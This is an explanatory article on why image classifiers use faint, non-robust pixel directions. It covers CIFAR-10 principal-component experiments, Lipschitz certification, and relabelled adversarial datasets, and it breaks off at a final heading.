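# Non-robust features in image data: why ordinary classifiers use low-magnitude directions and robust classifiers cannot

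## What makes an image feature robust or non-robust?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "frog" or "truck". Most are now neural networks, and training adjusts their parameters until their outputs match a large set of labelled examples. These networks are accurate on new pictures, but a change too small for a person to notice can switch the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues, studying security, showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by altering their inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

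Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. In one influential explanation, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain signals that predict the class well but are so faint that a tiny change to the image can reverse them. They called these signals non-robust features. Training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them, but a classifier that has to withstand small changes cannot depend on them. Defining these features exactly requires a way to measure changes to an image, and it helps to treat the image as a point in space.

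### Images, directions and classifiers

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to put all values between 0 and 1.

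A list of 3,072 numbers is a vector, or equivalently a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one. The position of an image x along u is the weighted sum u·x, found by multiplying each pixel value by the matching entry of u and adding the results. Such a sum is called a linear feature. If all entries of u are equal, the feature measures overall brightness. If they alternate in sign from each pixel to its neighbour, it measures fine checkerboard texture. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness but very little in this texture.

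A classifier computes one score per class from the 3,072 numbers and returns the class with the highest score. Its accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly.

### Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

An adversary is a hypothetical opponent who may add a perturbation δ to an image x before the classifier receives it. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, which is commonly measured by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An adversarial example is an image x + δ, with δ within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong.

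*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) set up a public leaderboard for robust classifiers and fixed the CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets at 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers choose budgets of this size so that the image's true class should stay the same. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses a smaller ℓ2 budget, 36/255 (about 0.14), which is common in work on provable robustness.

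A budget of a given size allows much larger changes under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may shift all 3,072 values by that amount at once. The ℓ2 length of that shift is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is twelve times the ℓ2 budget of 0.14. An ℓ2 budget of 0.14 allows a change of less than one intensity step out of 255 per value if the change is spread evenly over the whole image, or 36 steps if it is confined to one colour of one pixel. The adversary may also use the whole ℓ2 budget along any one direction u, and most of what follows depends on this option.

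Robust accuracy is the share of test examples (x, y), where y is the correct class, that satisfy

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At ε = 0, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. Stability alone is worth little, since a classifier that returns "frog" for every picture is perfectly stable but has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. For larger budgets, the classifier must be correct under infinitely many perturbations, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers therefore estimate it by running attacks. A typical attack moves the image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the budget. An example counts as a failure if the attack succeeds. Because a better attack might succeed on the remaining examples, the measured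 figure is an upper bound. The leaderboard uses a sequence of four attacks to keep that bound tight. Robust accuracy also covers only part of what people mean by robustness, since a slight rotation or change of colour can exceed any of these budgets and leave the class obvious.

### Adversarial training and certificates

Standard training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct answer. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

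minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here E stands for the average over examples. The procedure attacks every training image, adjusts the parameters to classify the attacked version correctly, and repeats. This somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained the same type of network both ways on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.1% of the unaltered test images correctly after standard training and 86.5% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The method also doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the inner search may miss the worst perturbation. The best robust accuracy that Brau and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, 74%, is based on attacks with this same limitation.

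A proof is possible when the network cannot react strongly to any small change. A network g is 1-Lipschitz if its vector of scores never moves further than the input does:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

If the adversary moves the image by ε, the score vector moves by at most ε. The most harmful movement of length ε lowers the correct score by ε/√2 and raises one rival score by ε/√2, which closes the gap between them by √2·ε. So if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the condition in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For ε = 36/255, the required lead is about 0.20. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the correct class has that lead. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and computing it takes only one run of the network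 per image.

The winning class's lead shows how robust a prediction is only if we also know how quickly that lead can shrink as the image changes, which a Lipschitz condition limits. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network gave the winning class a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a far smaller lead, yet no change smaller than about 0.24 could alter its prediction. Standard networks without attention layers also have a finite limit on how strongly they can react, but calculated estimates of it are loose. In one unconstrained network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the calculated limit was about 40 times the steepest response they could find. Designers therefore build networks from 1-Lipschitz layers, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz, and train them to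 produce large leads.

The resulting accuracies are well below those of ordinary classifiers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that an earlier 1-Lipschitz network with 236 million parameters correctly classified 73.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Its certified robust accuracy was 64.8% at the smallest radius and 47.1% at 108/255. These certified figures are lower bounds, so the network may be more robust than the certificate can prove, which would explain part of the gap from an ordinary network's 94%. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the network's accuracy was only 73.3% even without an adversary.

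### Variance and principal components

A change of 0.14 is large or small depending on how much the images themselves differ along the direction u. The variance along u is the average squared difference between an image's position u·x and the mean position. Its square root is the standard deviation σ, which gives the typical distance of an image from the mean along u. Unlike the variance, σ is in the same units as the ℓ2 budget ε, so we can compare them directly. A direction is low-magnitude if σ is small compared with ε, and high-magnitude if σ is large compared with ε.

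The first principal component of a set of images is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 components, one for each dimension. Together they form a rotated set of axes, and because rotation preserves lengths, an ℓ2 budget is the same in the new coordinates as in the old. The late components have the least variance, so they are a natural place to look for low-magnitude directions. Prach and Lampert did so by training classifiers on images from which they had removed the early components.

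Variance is a squared quantity, so a direction with one ten-thousandth of another's variance still has one hundredth of its standard deviation. Sorting components by variance also ignores the class labels, so a component may come first because photographs differ in brightness, whether or not brightness separates frogs from trucks.

### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions most authors use come from Ilyas and colleagues. They consider two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, and they shift and scale each one so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

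E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the two agree. Because of the scaling it cannot exceed 1. (If the average is negative, −f is the useful feature.) A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the agreement survives the worst perturbation of every image:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

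A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but does not satisfy the second condition for any γ ≥ 0, because the adversary can make its average agreement with the label negative. Both conditions concern averages over the data, so a robust feature can still fail on particular images.

Magnitude in pixel space appears nowhere in these formulas. After the rescaling, a brightness feature that varies enormously and a texture feature that hardly varies both have variance 1. The difference comes back only through δ, whose size the adversary's budget fixes in pixels. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked this out for linear features. For a direction u with standard deviation σ, the rescaled feature is u·x/σ, leaving aside the shift to mean 0. An ℓ2 adversary does most damage by moving the image along u itself, which shifts u·x by ε and the rescaled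 feature by ε/σ. The shift is the same for every image, and so

worst-case usefulness = ρ − ε/σ.

Multiplying ρ by σ undoes the rescaling and gives the class signal m = ρσ. If both classes are equally common, m is half the distance between their average positions along u, in pixel units. In terms of m, the formula is (m − ε)/σ, which is positive exactly when m exceeds ε. A change of 0.14 can reverse a class signal of ±0.05 but not one of ±1.

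It is easy to confuse how well a feature predicts (ρ), how much the data varies along it (σ), and how far apart the classes lie along it compared with the budget (m against ε). Four invented directions show that they come apart:

| Direction | Class signal m | Spread σ | Usefulness ρ | Worst-case usefulness at ε = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint signal, no other variation | ±0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | −1.8 |
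| Strong signal, no other variation | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Faint signal, much other variation | ±0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Strong signal, very much other variation | ±1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The faint signal in the top row and the strong signal below it both predict the class perfectly on unaltered images, so they have the same usefulness under the definition. They differ only when an adversary alters the images. The third direction has high variance but is non-robust because hardly any of that variance is related to the class. The fourth is a mediocre predictor, but the adversary can barely weaken it. The class signal m can never exceed σ because ρ is at most 1. A linear feature along a low-magnitude direction is therefore never robust, however well it predicts, while one along a high-magnitude direction may or may not be.

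The formula covers single linear features, but a network can also use non-linear ones. If one class occupies both ends of a direction and the other class the middle, their averages coincide and m is zero, yet a non-linear function of the position can separate them. The separation is robust only if the occupied regions are more than 2ε apart. When the class signal is ±m and nothing else varies along the direction, the regions are 2m apart, so the two conditions agree.

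### Limits of the definitions

Because any function can be called a feature, Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. For example, a new unit direction can have weight 0.1 on the strong direction from the second row of the table and weight close to 1 on a direction along which all images are practically alike. Images lie at ±0.1 along this new direction, and rescaling to variance 1 brings ρ back to 1. Its worst-case usefulness is 1 − 0.14/0.1, or about −0.4, so it counts as non-robust even though all of its information comes from a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and replied that their experiments with relabelled images exclude this kind of mixture, so the evidence is stronger than the definition. Goh considered it an open problem to find a definition that separates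 such mixtures from other useful, non-robust features.

Later authors have mostly kept the 2019 wording and adapted it. With more than two classes, "reversed" needs a new meaning, so *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature for class c non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with some other class; losing the original signal is not enough. Springer and colleagues use "feature" only for the units in a network's last layer before the class scores, and "pattern" for what those units respond to in the image. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to small parts of a recognisable object, such as a dog's nose, from those that respond to accidental regularities in the dataset. In either case, the feature belongs to a particular network, whereas a direction in pixel space exists whether or not any network uses it.

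Not every adversarial example involves a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the same definition of non-robust features but distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are perturbations that exploit a network's decision boundary without using any signal that predicts the class. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed for this possibility in their paper. Evidence that images contain useful low-magnitude directions therefore does not rule out other causes for some adversarial examples.

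Prach and Lampert argue that defining a feature as any function from images to numbers is too general to be very informative about a dataset. They consider only linear subspaces, such as the span of the last thousand principal components, and compare the variance of the data inside a subspace with the accuracy a classifier can reach there. The comparison involves no rescaling, so if a classifier does well in a subspace with almost none of the variance, the signal is small in pixel units, and we can compare its size directly with ε.

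## Do real images contain low-magnitude directions that predict the class?

Prach and Lampert looked in CIFAR-10 for low-magnitude directions that predict the class. They kept only some of the images' principal components and trained classifiers on those.

### The experiment

They computed the components from the training images. To keep components 1 to 16 of an image, for example, they multiplied each of those 16 directions by the image's position along it and added the results. The sum is again a list of 3,072 numbers, which they arranged as a 32 by 32 colour image. They treated the test images the same way, using the same components.

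The reduced version is still an image, so they could train their usual networks on it without changing the set-up. They trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network. The standard network has eight convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that this network reaches about 93.7% accuracy on the full test images after 24 passes through the training data. They usually trained the 1-Lipschitz type for 3,000 passes, and they certified this network for the ℓ2 budget of 0.14. They subtracted the average colour from the images but did not rescale them.

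| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network: test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: certified robust accuracy, training images | 1-Lipschitz network: certified robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 2049–3072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
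| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The standard networks classified at least 99% of their training images correctly in every row. Their test accuracies therefore differ because some components generalise to new photographs much better than others.

### Faint components that predict the class

Components 513 to 3072 hold about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network given only these components classified 85% of the test images correctly. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, accuracy was still 39%, almost four times the 10% expected from guessing.

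A CIFAR-10 pixel intensity typically differs from its average by about a quarter of the full range, or 64 of the 255 steps. This deviation scales with the square root of the variance, so an image reduced to 2% of the variance keeps 14% of the deviation, or about 9 steps. The network that reached 39% used images with 0.02% of the variance, where the typical deviation is slightly less than one step, the smallest difference an image file can store.

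We can use the same figures to roughly compare the standard deviation along these directions with the budget. The total variance is about 3,072 × 0.25², or 190. If we spread 2% of it over 2,560 directions, the typical standard deviation σ along each is about 0.04, less than a third of the budget of 0.14. For the last 1,024 components, σ is about 0.006. Most of these directions are therefore low-magnitude, so linear features along them cannot be robust.

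The 1-Lipschitz network's certified robust accuracy was 9% on components 513 to 3072 and 0% on the last 1,024, both below the 10% from always predicting the same class. It did no better on its training images, which the standard network had learned almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that no robust classifier exists for these images. Prach and Lampert used the same type of loss as for full images, which trains the network towards margins of a fixed size and may work poorly on such faint images.

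The 85% also comes from 2,560 directions taken together, and a network can combine many directions that are each almost useless alone. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) took the CIFAR-10 components ten at a time and estimated how much an image's position along those ten directions reduces uncertainty about its class. The earliest components were the most informative, but groups throughout the sequence, including the last ones, were more informative about the class than in a control with shuffled labels.

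Ramesh and colleagues also trained networks on separate bands of components. On the band with the least variance, test accuracy was 20%, twice chance but well below Prach and Lampert's 39%. The two figures are hard to compare because the networks and the training differed. Unlike Prach and Lampert, Ramesh and colleagues did not vary the training images with random crops, flips or blanked-out patches.

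The late components are also fairly stable across samples of the dataset. Ramesh and colleagues recomputed the components on random samples of 5,000 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the late ones spanned similar subspaces each time, although the early ones were more stable.

### What happens when the faint components are missing

A standard network can learn a lot from components 513 to 3072, but it loses little accuracy without them. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 512 components, its accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. The 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy fell from 62% to 61%, as one would expect if it had made almost no use of the removed components.

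Components beyond the 512th cannot by themselves explain why robust classifiers do so much worse than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. If they could, deleting them should lower the standard network's accuracy to roughly that of the robust one. Deleting them only shrinks the difference between ordinary and robust accuracy from 94 − 62 = 32 points to 91 − 61 = 30 points.

The results are compatible because the two parts of the image largely repeat the same information. One network was right on 91% of the test images using the first 512 components, and another was right on 85% using only the remaining ones. The two networks must therefore both have been right on at least 76% of the images, although they shared no directions. Ramesh and colleagues tried to measure this overlap directly and found that only the highest-variance components carried much information about the class that other components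 lacked. Their calculation assumes that images and labels are jointly Gaussian, which cannot be true of ten discrete classes, and they acknowledge that the approximation could be poor.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how much networks rely on low-variance components when they have the whole image. They trained networks on complete images and then removed the high-variance components at test time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to chance, and they concluded that the networks mostly use the high-variance components. But an image without its broad shapes and colours looks very different from the training images, so a network might fail on it even if it normally uses the low-variance components in combination with the rest. In a second analysis, they estimated how much each band of components adds to accuracy, averaged over different selections of the other bands. High-variance bands again contributed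 most, but low-variance bands also contributed.

The 32 points do not seem to come from the design of the 1-Lipschitz network, although the two accuracy figures in each row of the table belong to different networks. Prach and Lampert trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on the full images with different settings of one loss function. One setting rescaled the class scores so that even tiny leads counted in full, and the network reached 93.2% accuracy with a certified robust accuracy of 0%. Another setting rewarded large leads, and the network reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The architecture can therefore match an ordinary classifier when it is not trained to be robust. About half of the 31.5 points between 93.2% and 61.7% come from lower accuracy on unaltered images. The other half come from images that the robust version classified correctly but without a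 large enough lead to be certified.

### The middle components

Most of the difference must then arise within the first 512 components, though probably not much of it comes from the first 16. These hold 72% of the variance, and σ along them is typically about 2.9, some twenty times the budget, so an adversary can hardly move an image along them. But they predict the class poorly. With them, the standard network reached only 43% accuracy on test images, and the 1-Lipschitz network reached 31%. Sixteen numbers can describe little more than large patches of light and colour, which may be the same for a white truck and a white ship.

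The 1-Lipschitz network also failed differently here than on the faint components. It fit the first 16 components robustly, reaching a certified robust accuracy of 64% on the training images, or 97% when Prach and Lampert trained it without random crops and other alterations. But what it learned didn't carry over to new photographs.

They then combined the first 16 components with components 513 to 3072, omitting those in between. On these images, a standard network reached 86% accuracy and the 1-Lipschitz network reached 35% certified robust accuracy. They take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial dataset in their theorem, in which the large features are hard to generalise from and one tiny feature reveals the label. The resemblance is weaker for real CIFAR-10 images, which also contain components 17 to 512. Restoring these components raises the 1-Lipschitz network's certified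 robust accuracy from 35% to 62%, while the standard network gains only 8 points. The 1-Lipschitz network benefits much less from components 513 to 3072, gaining just 4 points when they are added to the first 16.

Components 17 to 512 may also contain much of what a robust network cannot use. They share about 26% of the variance, which gives a typical σ of about 0.32, a little over twice the budget. But an adversary only has to overcome the class signal, m = ρσ. At σ = 0.32, a linear feature with usefulness ρ = 0.3 has a class signal of about 0.1, which a change of 0.14 can reverse. A standard network could add up hundreds of such features, but a robust network could not rely on any one of them alone, even though the directions are not low-magnitude. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) offers some support for this, finding that the middle components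 appear to contribute more individually to adversarial perturbations than the others.

Alternatively, the middle components may contain signals large enough to remain after the adversary's perturbation, but 50,000 images may be too few for a robust network to learn them. The table can't distinguish between the two explanations because it has no row for components 17 to 512 alone and doesn't show which middle components the standard network uses and the robust one ignores.

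The boundary between low-variance and high-variance directions is partly a matter of convention, and this has already led to one disagreement. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that the low-variance part of images matters more for classification than the high-variance part. Ramesh and colleagues conclude the opposite, but say that the two sets of numerical results do not conflict. Balestriero and LeCun compared parts with equal total variance, so the low-variance part needed nearly all the components to match the first few. On CIFAR-10, the first 16 components hold more variance than the other 3,056 together.

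### Other datasets, features and robust networks

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and fine detail might matter less in larger photographs that show objects clearly. Ramesh and colleagues therefore turned to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Principal components took too much computation at that image size, so they separated the images by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across an image. This is a reasonable substitute because the correlation between two pixels in a photograph depends mostly on the distance between them, which makes the principal components resemble wave patterns, ordered from broad to fine. When they kept only a band of fairly high frequencies, people could no longer recognise the pictures, but a network trained on them reached more than 65% test accuracy.

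The ImageNet result shows that fine detail is useful in larger images too, but it is weaker evidence about magnitude. A band of high frequencies contains far more directions than an equally wide band of low ones, so it can hold a lot of variance in total even if each direction has little. Ramesh and colleagues also didn't train robust networks on these bands. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* provides evidence from outside everyday photographs, but it studies features learned by networks and does not sort directions by variance.

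Principal components are also a crude way to divide up an image. Each one assigns a fixed weight to every pixel, whereas a network can respond to an ear or a wheel wherever it appears. A sharp outline contributes to both broad and fine components, so removing the first 512 leaves a faint trace of the object's edges. Some of the 85% may therefore come from shapes that people also use to recognize objects. A network given the whole image could detect the same outline from its strong, broad components, and that signal might well be robust.

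The table's robust results come from 1-Lipschitz networks, whose certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing instead adds random noise to an image many times and returns the classifier's most frequent answer. Prach estimated its robust accuracy on the full images and found that the same training data allows higher values than 1-Lipschitz networks currently reach, so 62% is not the most that CIFAR-10 permits. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) combines smoothing with a projection that makes the classifier provably immune to changes confined to the low-variance components, but also discards any class information in them. An adversarially trained network might achieve higher robust accuracy than the certified 9% on components 513 to 3072, but Prach and Lampert's comparison did not include one.

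## Can a classifier learn from non-robust features alone?

Prach and Lampert could isolate faint signals in CIFAR-10 because they worked with fixed directions in pixel space, which a projection either keeps or removes. A projection cannot isolate the features a trained network uses, because those features may respond to the same shape anywhere in the image.

Useful non-robust features are hard to find individually, even among linear features. Goh examined the principal components of CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs and found none that was clearly both useful and non-robust, because the components an adversary could easily reverse also predicted the class poorly. He then summed all the components below a certain level of robustness, giving each the sign that agreed with the label, and the sum was both useful and non-robust. A network may combine weak signals in a similar way, but nobody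 can identify the combination from its parameters.

Ilyas and colleagues got around this problem by using trained networks to alter the images so that only some features still predicted the label. They then trained new networks on the altered images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs. If a new network does well on these photographs, the features that still predicted the label in its training set must have been enough to learn the task from.

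### Images rebuilt to match a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each image x, the last layer before the class scores produces a list of numbers g(x), called activations. The class scores are weighted sums of these activations, so g(x) contains everything the network uses to choose a class.

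For each training image x, they picked another training image x₀ at random and changed its pixels in 1,000 small steps until its activations were close to those of x:

minimise over x_r: ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, starting from x_r = x₀.

The finished image x_r has the label of x, and the robust network responds to it almost as it does to x. Features that this network doesn't use should keep roughly the values they had in x₀, whose class is unrelated to the new label. If so, only the robust network's features predict the label in this "robustified" set. Those other features keep their values only approximately, since the steps that produce x_r may change them too.

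They then used standard training to train a new network on the robustified images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network.

| Training method and images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
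| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network trained on robustified images resisted many attacks, even though it was trained without adversarial examples. The control network did not, so the rebuilding procedure alone doesn't produce robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which signals the training images contain. The network trained on robustified images was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, especially at the larger budget. Part of this gap arose because robustified images differ from real ones. At ε = 0.25, robust accuracy was 62% on new robustified images but only 48% on real test images.

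### Small perturbations with new labels

To test non-robust features on their own, Ilyas and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50. For each training image, they chose a target class t and ran a 100-step attack, with an ℓ2 perturbation of at most 0.5, to make the network classify the image as t. They saved the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label, such as a frog labelled "horse".

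They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-label set, each image's target is drawn at random from the ten classes, so a frog is equally likely to get any label and the visible content doesn't predict the label. In the fixed-label set, each image's target is the class after its own on the CIFAR-10 list, so all dogs are labeled "frog", all frogs are labeled "horse", and trucks, which are last on the list, are labeled "airplane".

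They built the same sets from Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine groups such as dogs, fish and insects. For these larger images, they used a budget of 3. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
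| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The Restricted ImageNet percentages depend heavily on how well a network recognises dogs, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the dataset's nine groups are dogs.

The fixed-label result is lower but stronger evidence. In the random-label set, the visible content is useless for predicting the label, so a network can ignore it without loss, and even a slight visible trace of the target class could help. In the fixed-label set, the visible content predicts the label perfectly, but that prediction is wrong on real photographs. A network that relied on visible content would call every unaltered frog a horse and score close to 0%. To recognise a frog, it has to give more weight to the signals the perturbations added than to the frog's visible shape. The network trained on this set returned the true class for 43.7% of the test images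 and the next class on the list for only 16.2%.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a fixed-label set by attacking a robust network. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so these images contain little non-robust signal for the new label. This time the trained network predicted the true class for 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%. It had learned the visible content, as expected when nothing else predicts the label well.

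Other researchers have repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones, and Springer and colleagues obtained 46.8% and 21.9%. All of these are above chance, but the fixed-label figure differs by a factor of two between studies, so 43.7% is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy a classifier can reach from non-robust features alone. Tuning is also difficult, because held-out images from the constructed sets carry the same wrong labels and so can't be used to decide when to stop training.

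The effect does not seem specific to the CIFAR-10 test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, Ilyas and colleagues' networks reached 55% accuracy after training on random labels and 44% after training on fixed labels.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture and different training images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network also reverses them in others. The shared errors would be hard to explain if adversarial examples exploited quirks in one network's parameters.

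If their argument is right, an architecture that learns more from the fixed-label set, which contains the non-robust features of a ResNet-50, should also tend to learn those features from ordinary images. Attacks designed for a ResNet-50 should then fool it more often. They trained five architectures on the fixed-label set, and those with higher test accuracy were more vulnerable to transferred attacks. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the other network returned the attacker's target class. Five architectures are a small sample, though, and an architecture that closely resembles a ResNet-50 could score highly on both measures for other reasons.

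### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

The most direct challenge to the random-label result is that the perturbations may contain faint robust features of the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence suggesting some leakage. When they made the random-label set by attacking a robust network, the perturbations should have contained little non-robust signal, but a new network trained on that set still reached 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

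Ilyas and colleagues accept that some robust features leak into the random-label set, but leakage cannot explain the fixed-label result. In the fixed-label set, pictures of frogs are labelled "horse", and any visible trace of a horse in them is much fainter than the frog. A network that relies on robust features will therefore learn to call frogs horses. The random-label figure probably overstates what non-robust features can do alone, while the fixed-label figure may understate it because the network has to overcome misleading visible content.

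The fixed-label set also answers Goh's objection about mixed features, which combine a robust feature with a useless one. In the earlier example, a change of 0.14 reverses the mixed feature, but almost all of that change is along the useless direction. The image moves along the strong direction only from 1 to about 0.99.

A network trained on such images with fixed new labels could learn the movement along the useless direction, which would not help it classify unaltered photographs. It could also learn to associate the strong direction with the wrong label, and would then misclassify them. But the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the fixed-label set classified many real test images correctly, so the perturbations must have changed something that predicts the class in real photographs.

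Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, instead considers the experiments with perturbed images a special case of learning from errors. He trained a network on unmodified images that all had wrong labels, and it still classified original test images correctly at a non-trivial rate. If a network mistakes a frog for a horse, something in the picture probably resembles what the network learned about horses, and another network can learn from the mistake. In the perturbed images, an attack added this resemblance deliberately.

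Wallace's result makes the success of the relabelled sets less surprising, but the two explanations are compatible. Something in the images still has to connect the wrong labels with the right classes. In the perturbed sets, the attack's changes must fit within a budget of 0.5. Unmodified images have no such limit, so the connection could be an obvious resemblance, such as a similar background.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

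In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and do not contain features another network can learn from. His attack pushes the attacked network towards the target class while keeping a group of separately trained networks at the original class. A perturbation that reversed features shared by all the networks would change the other networks' predictions too, so the attack has to exploit something peculiar to the attacked network.

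*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeats this experiment on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary attacks. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network will remain vulnerable as long as nothing discourages it from using non-robust features, whatever other weaknesses it has. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

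How common each kind is depends on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this using four other networks, trained in the same way as the attacked network but from different random starting values. For each successful attack, it measures how much the perturbation changes the four networks' average output, then divides that change by the typical difference in output between an unaltered image of the original class and one of the target class. A result near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, which suggests that the attack altered features they share with the attacked network. A result near 0 suggests an adversarial bug.

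On a standard ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 51% of the successful attacks scored below 0.05. The share was 32% at 3/255 and 0.1% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. With a small budget, an attacker can often exploit only the quirks of one network, while a larger budget also allows changes to the features that networks share. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 26% at 8/255 and fell to about 2% only at 32/255.

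The two kinds of adversarial example also differ in how fragile they are. After the same slight crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95% of the time, while 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the true class.

A further test used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters for which small changes barely increase the loss. It reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.05 from 51% to 9% at the smallest budget, but it didn't make the shared features more robust. The average ℓ2 change needed to alter them was 0.38 with or without this method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Training can therefore remove many bugs and leave the non-robust features in place.

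This evidence depends on taking transfer between copies as a sign of features in the data. But the copies share an architecture, and a weakness in it could appear in every copy without reflecting anything in the photographs. The researchers expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum.

### What the non-robust features respond to

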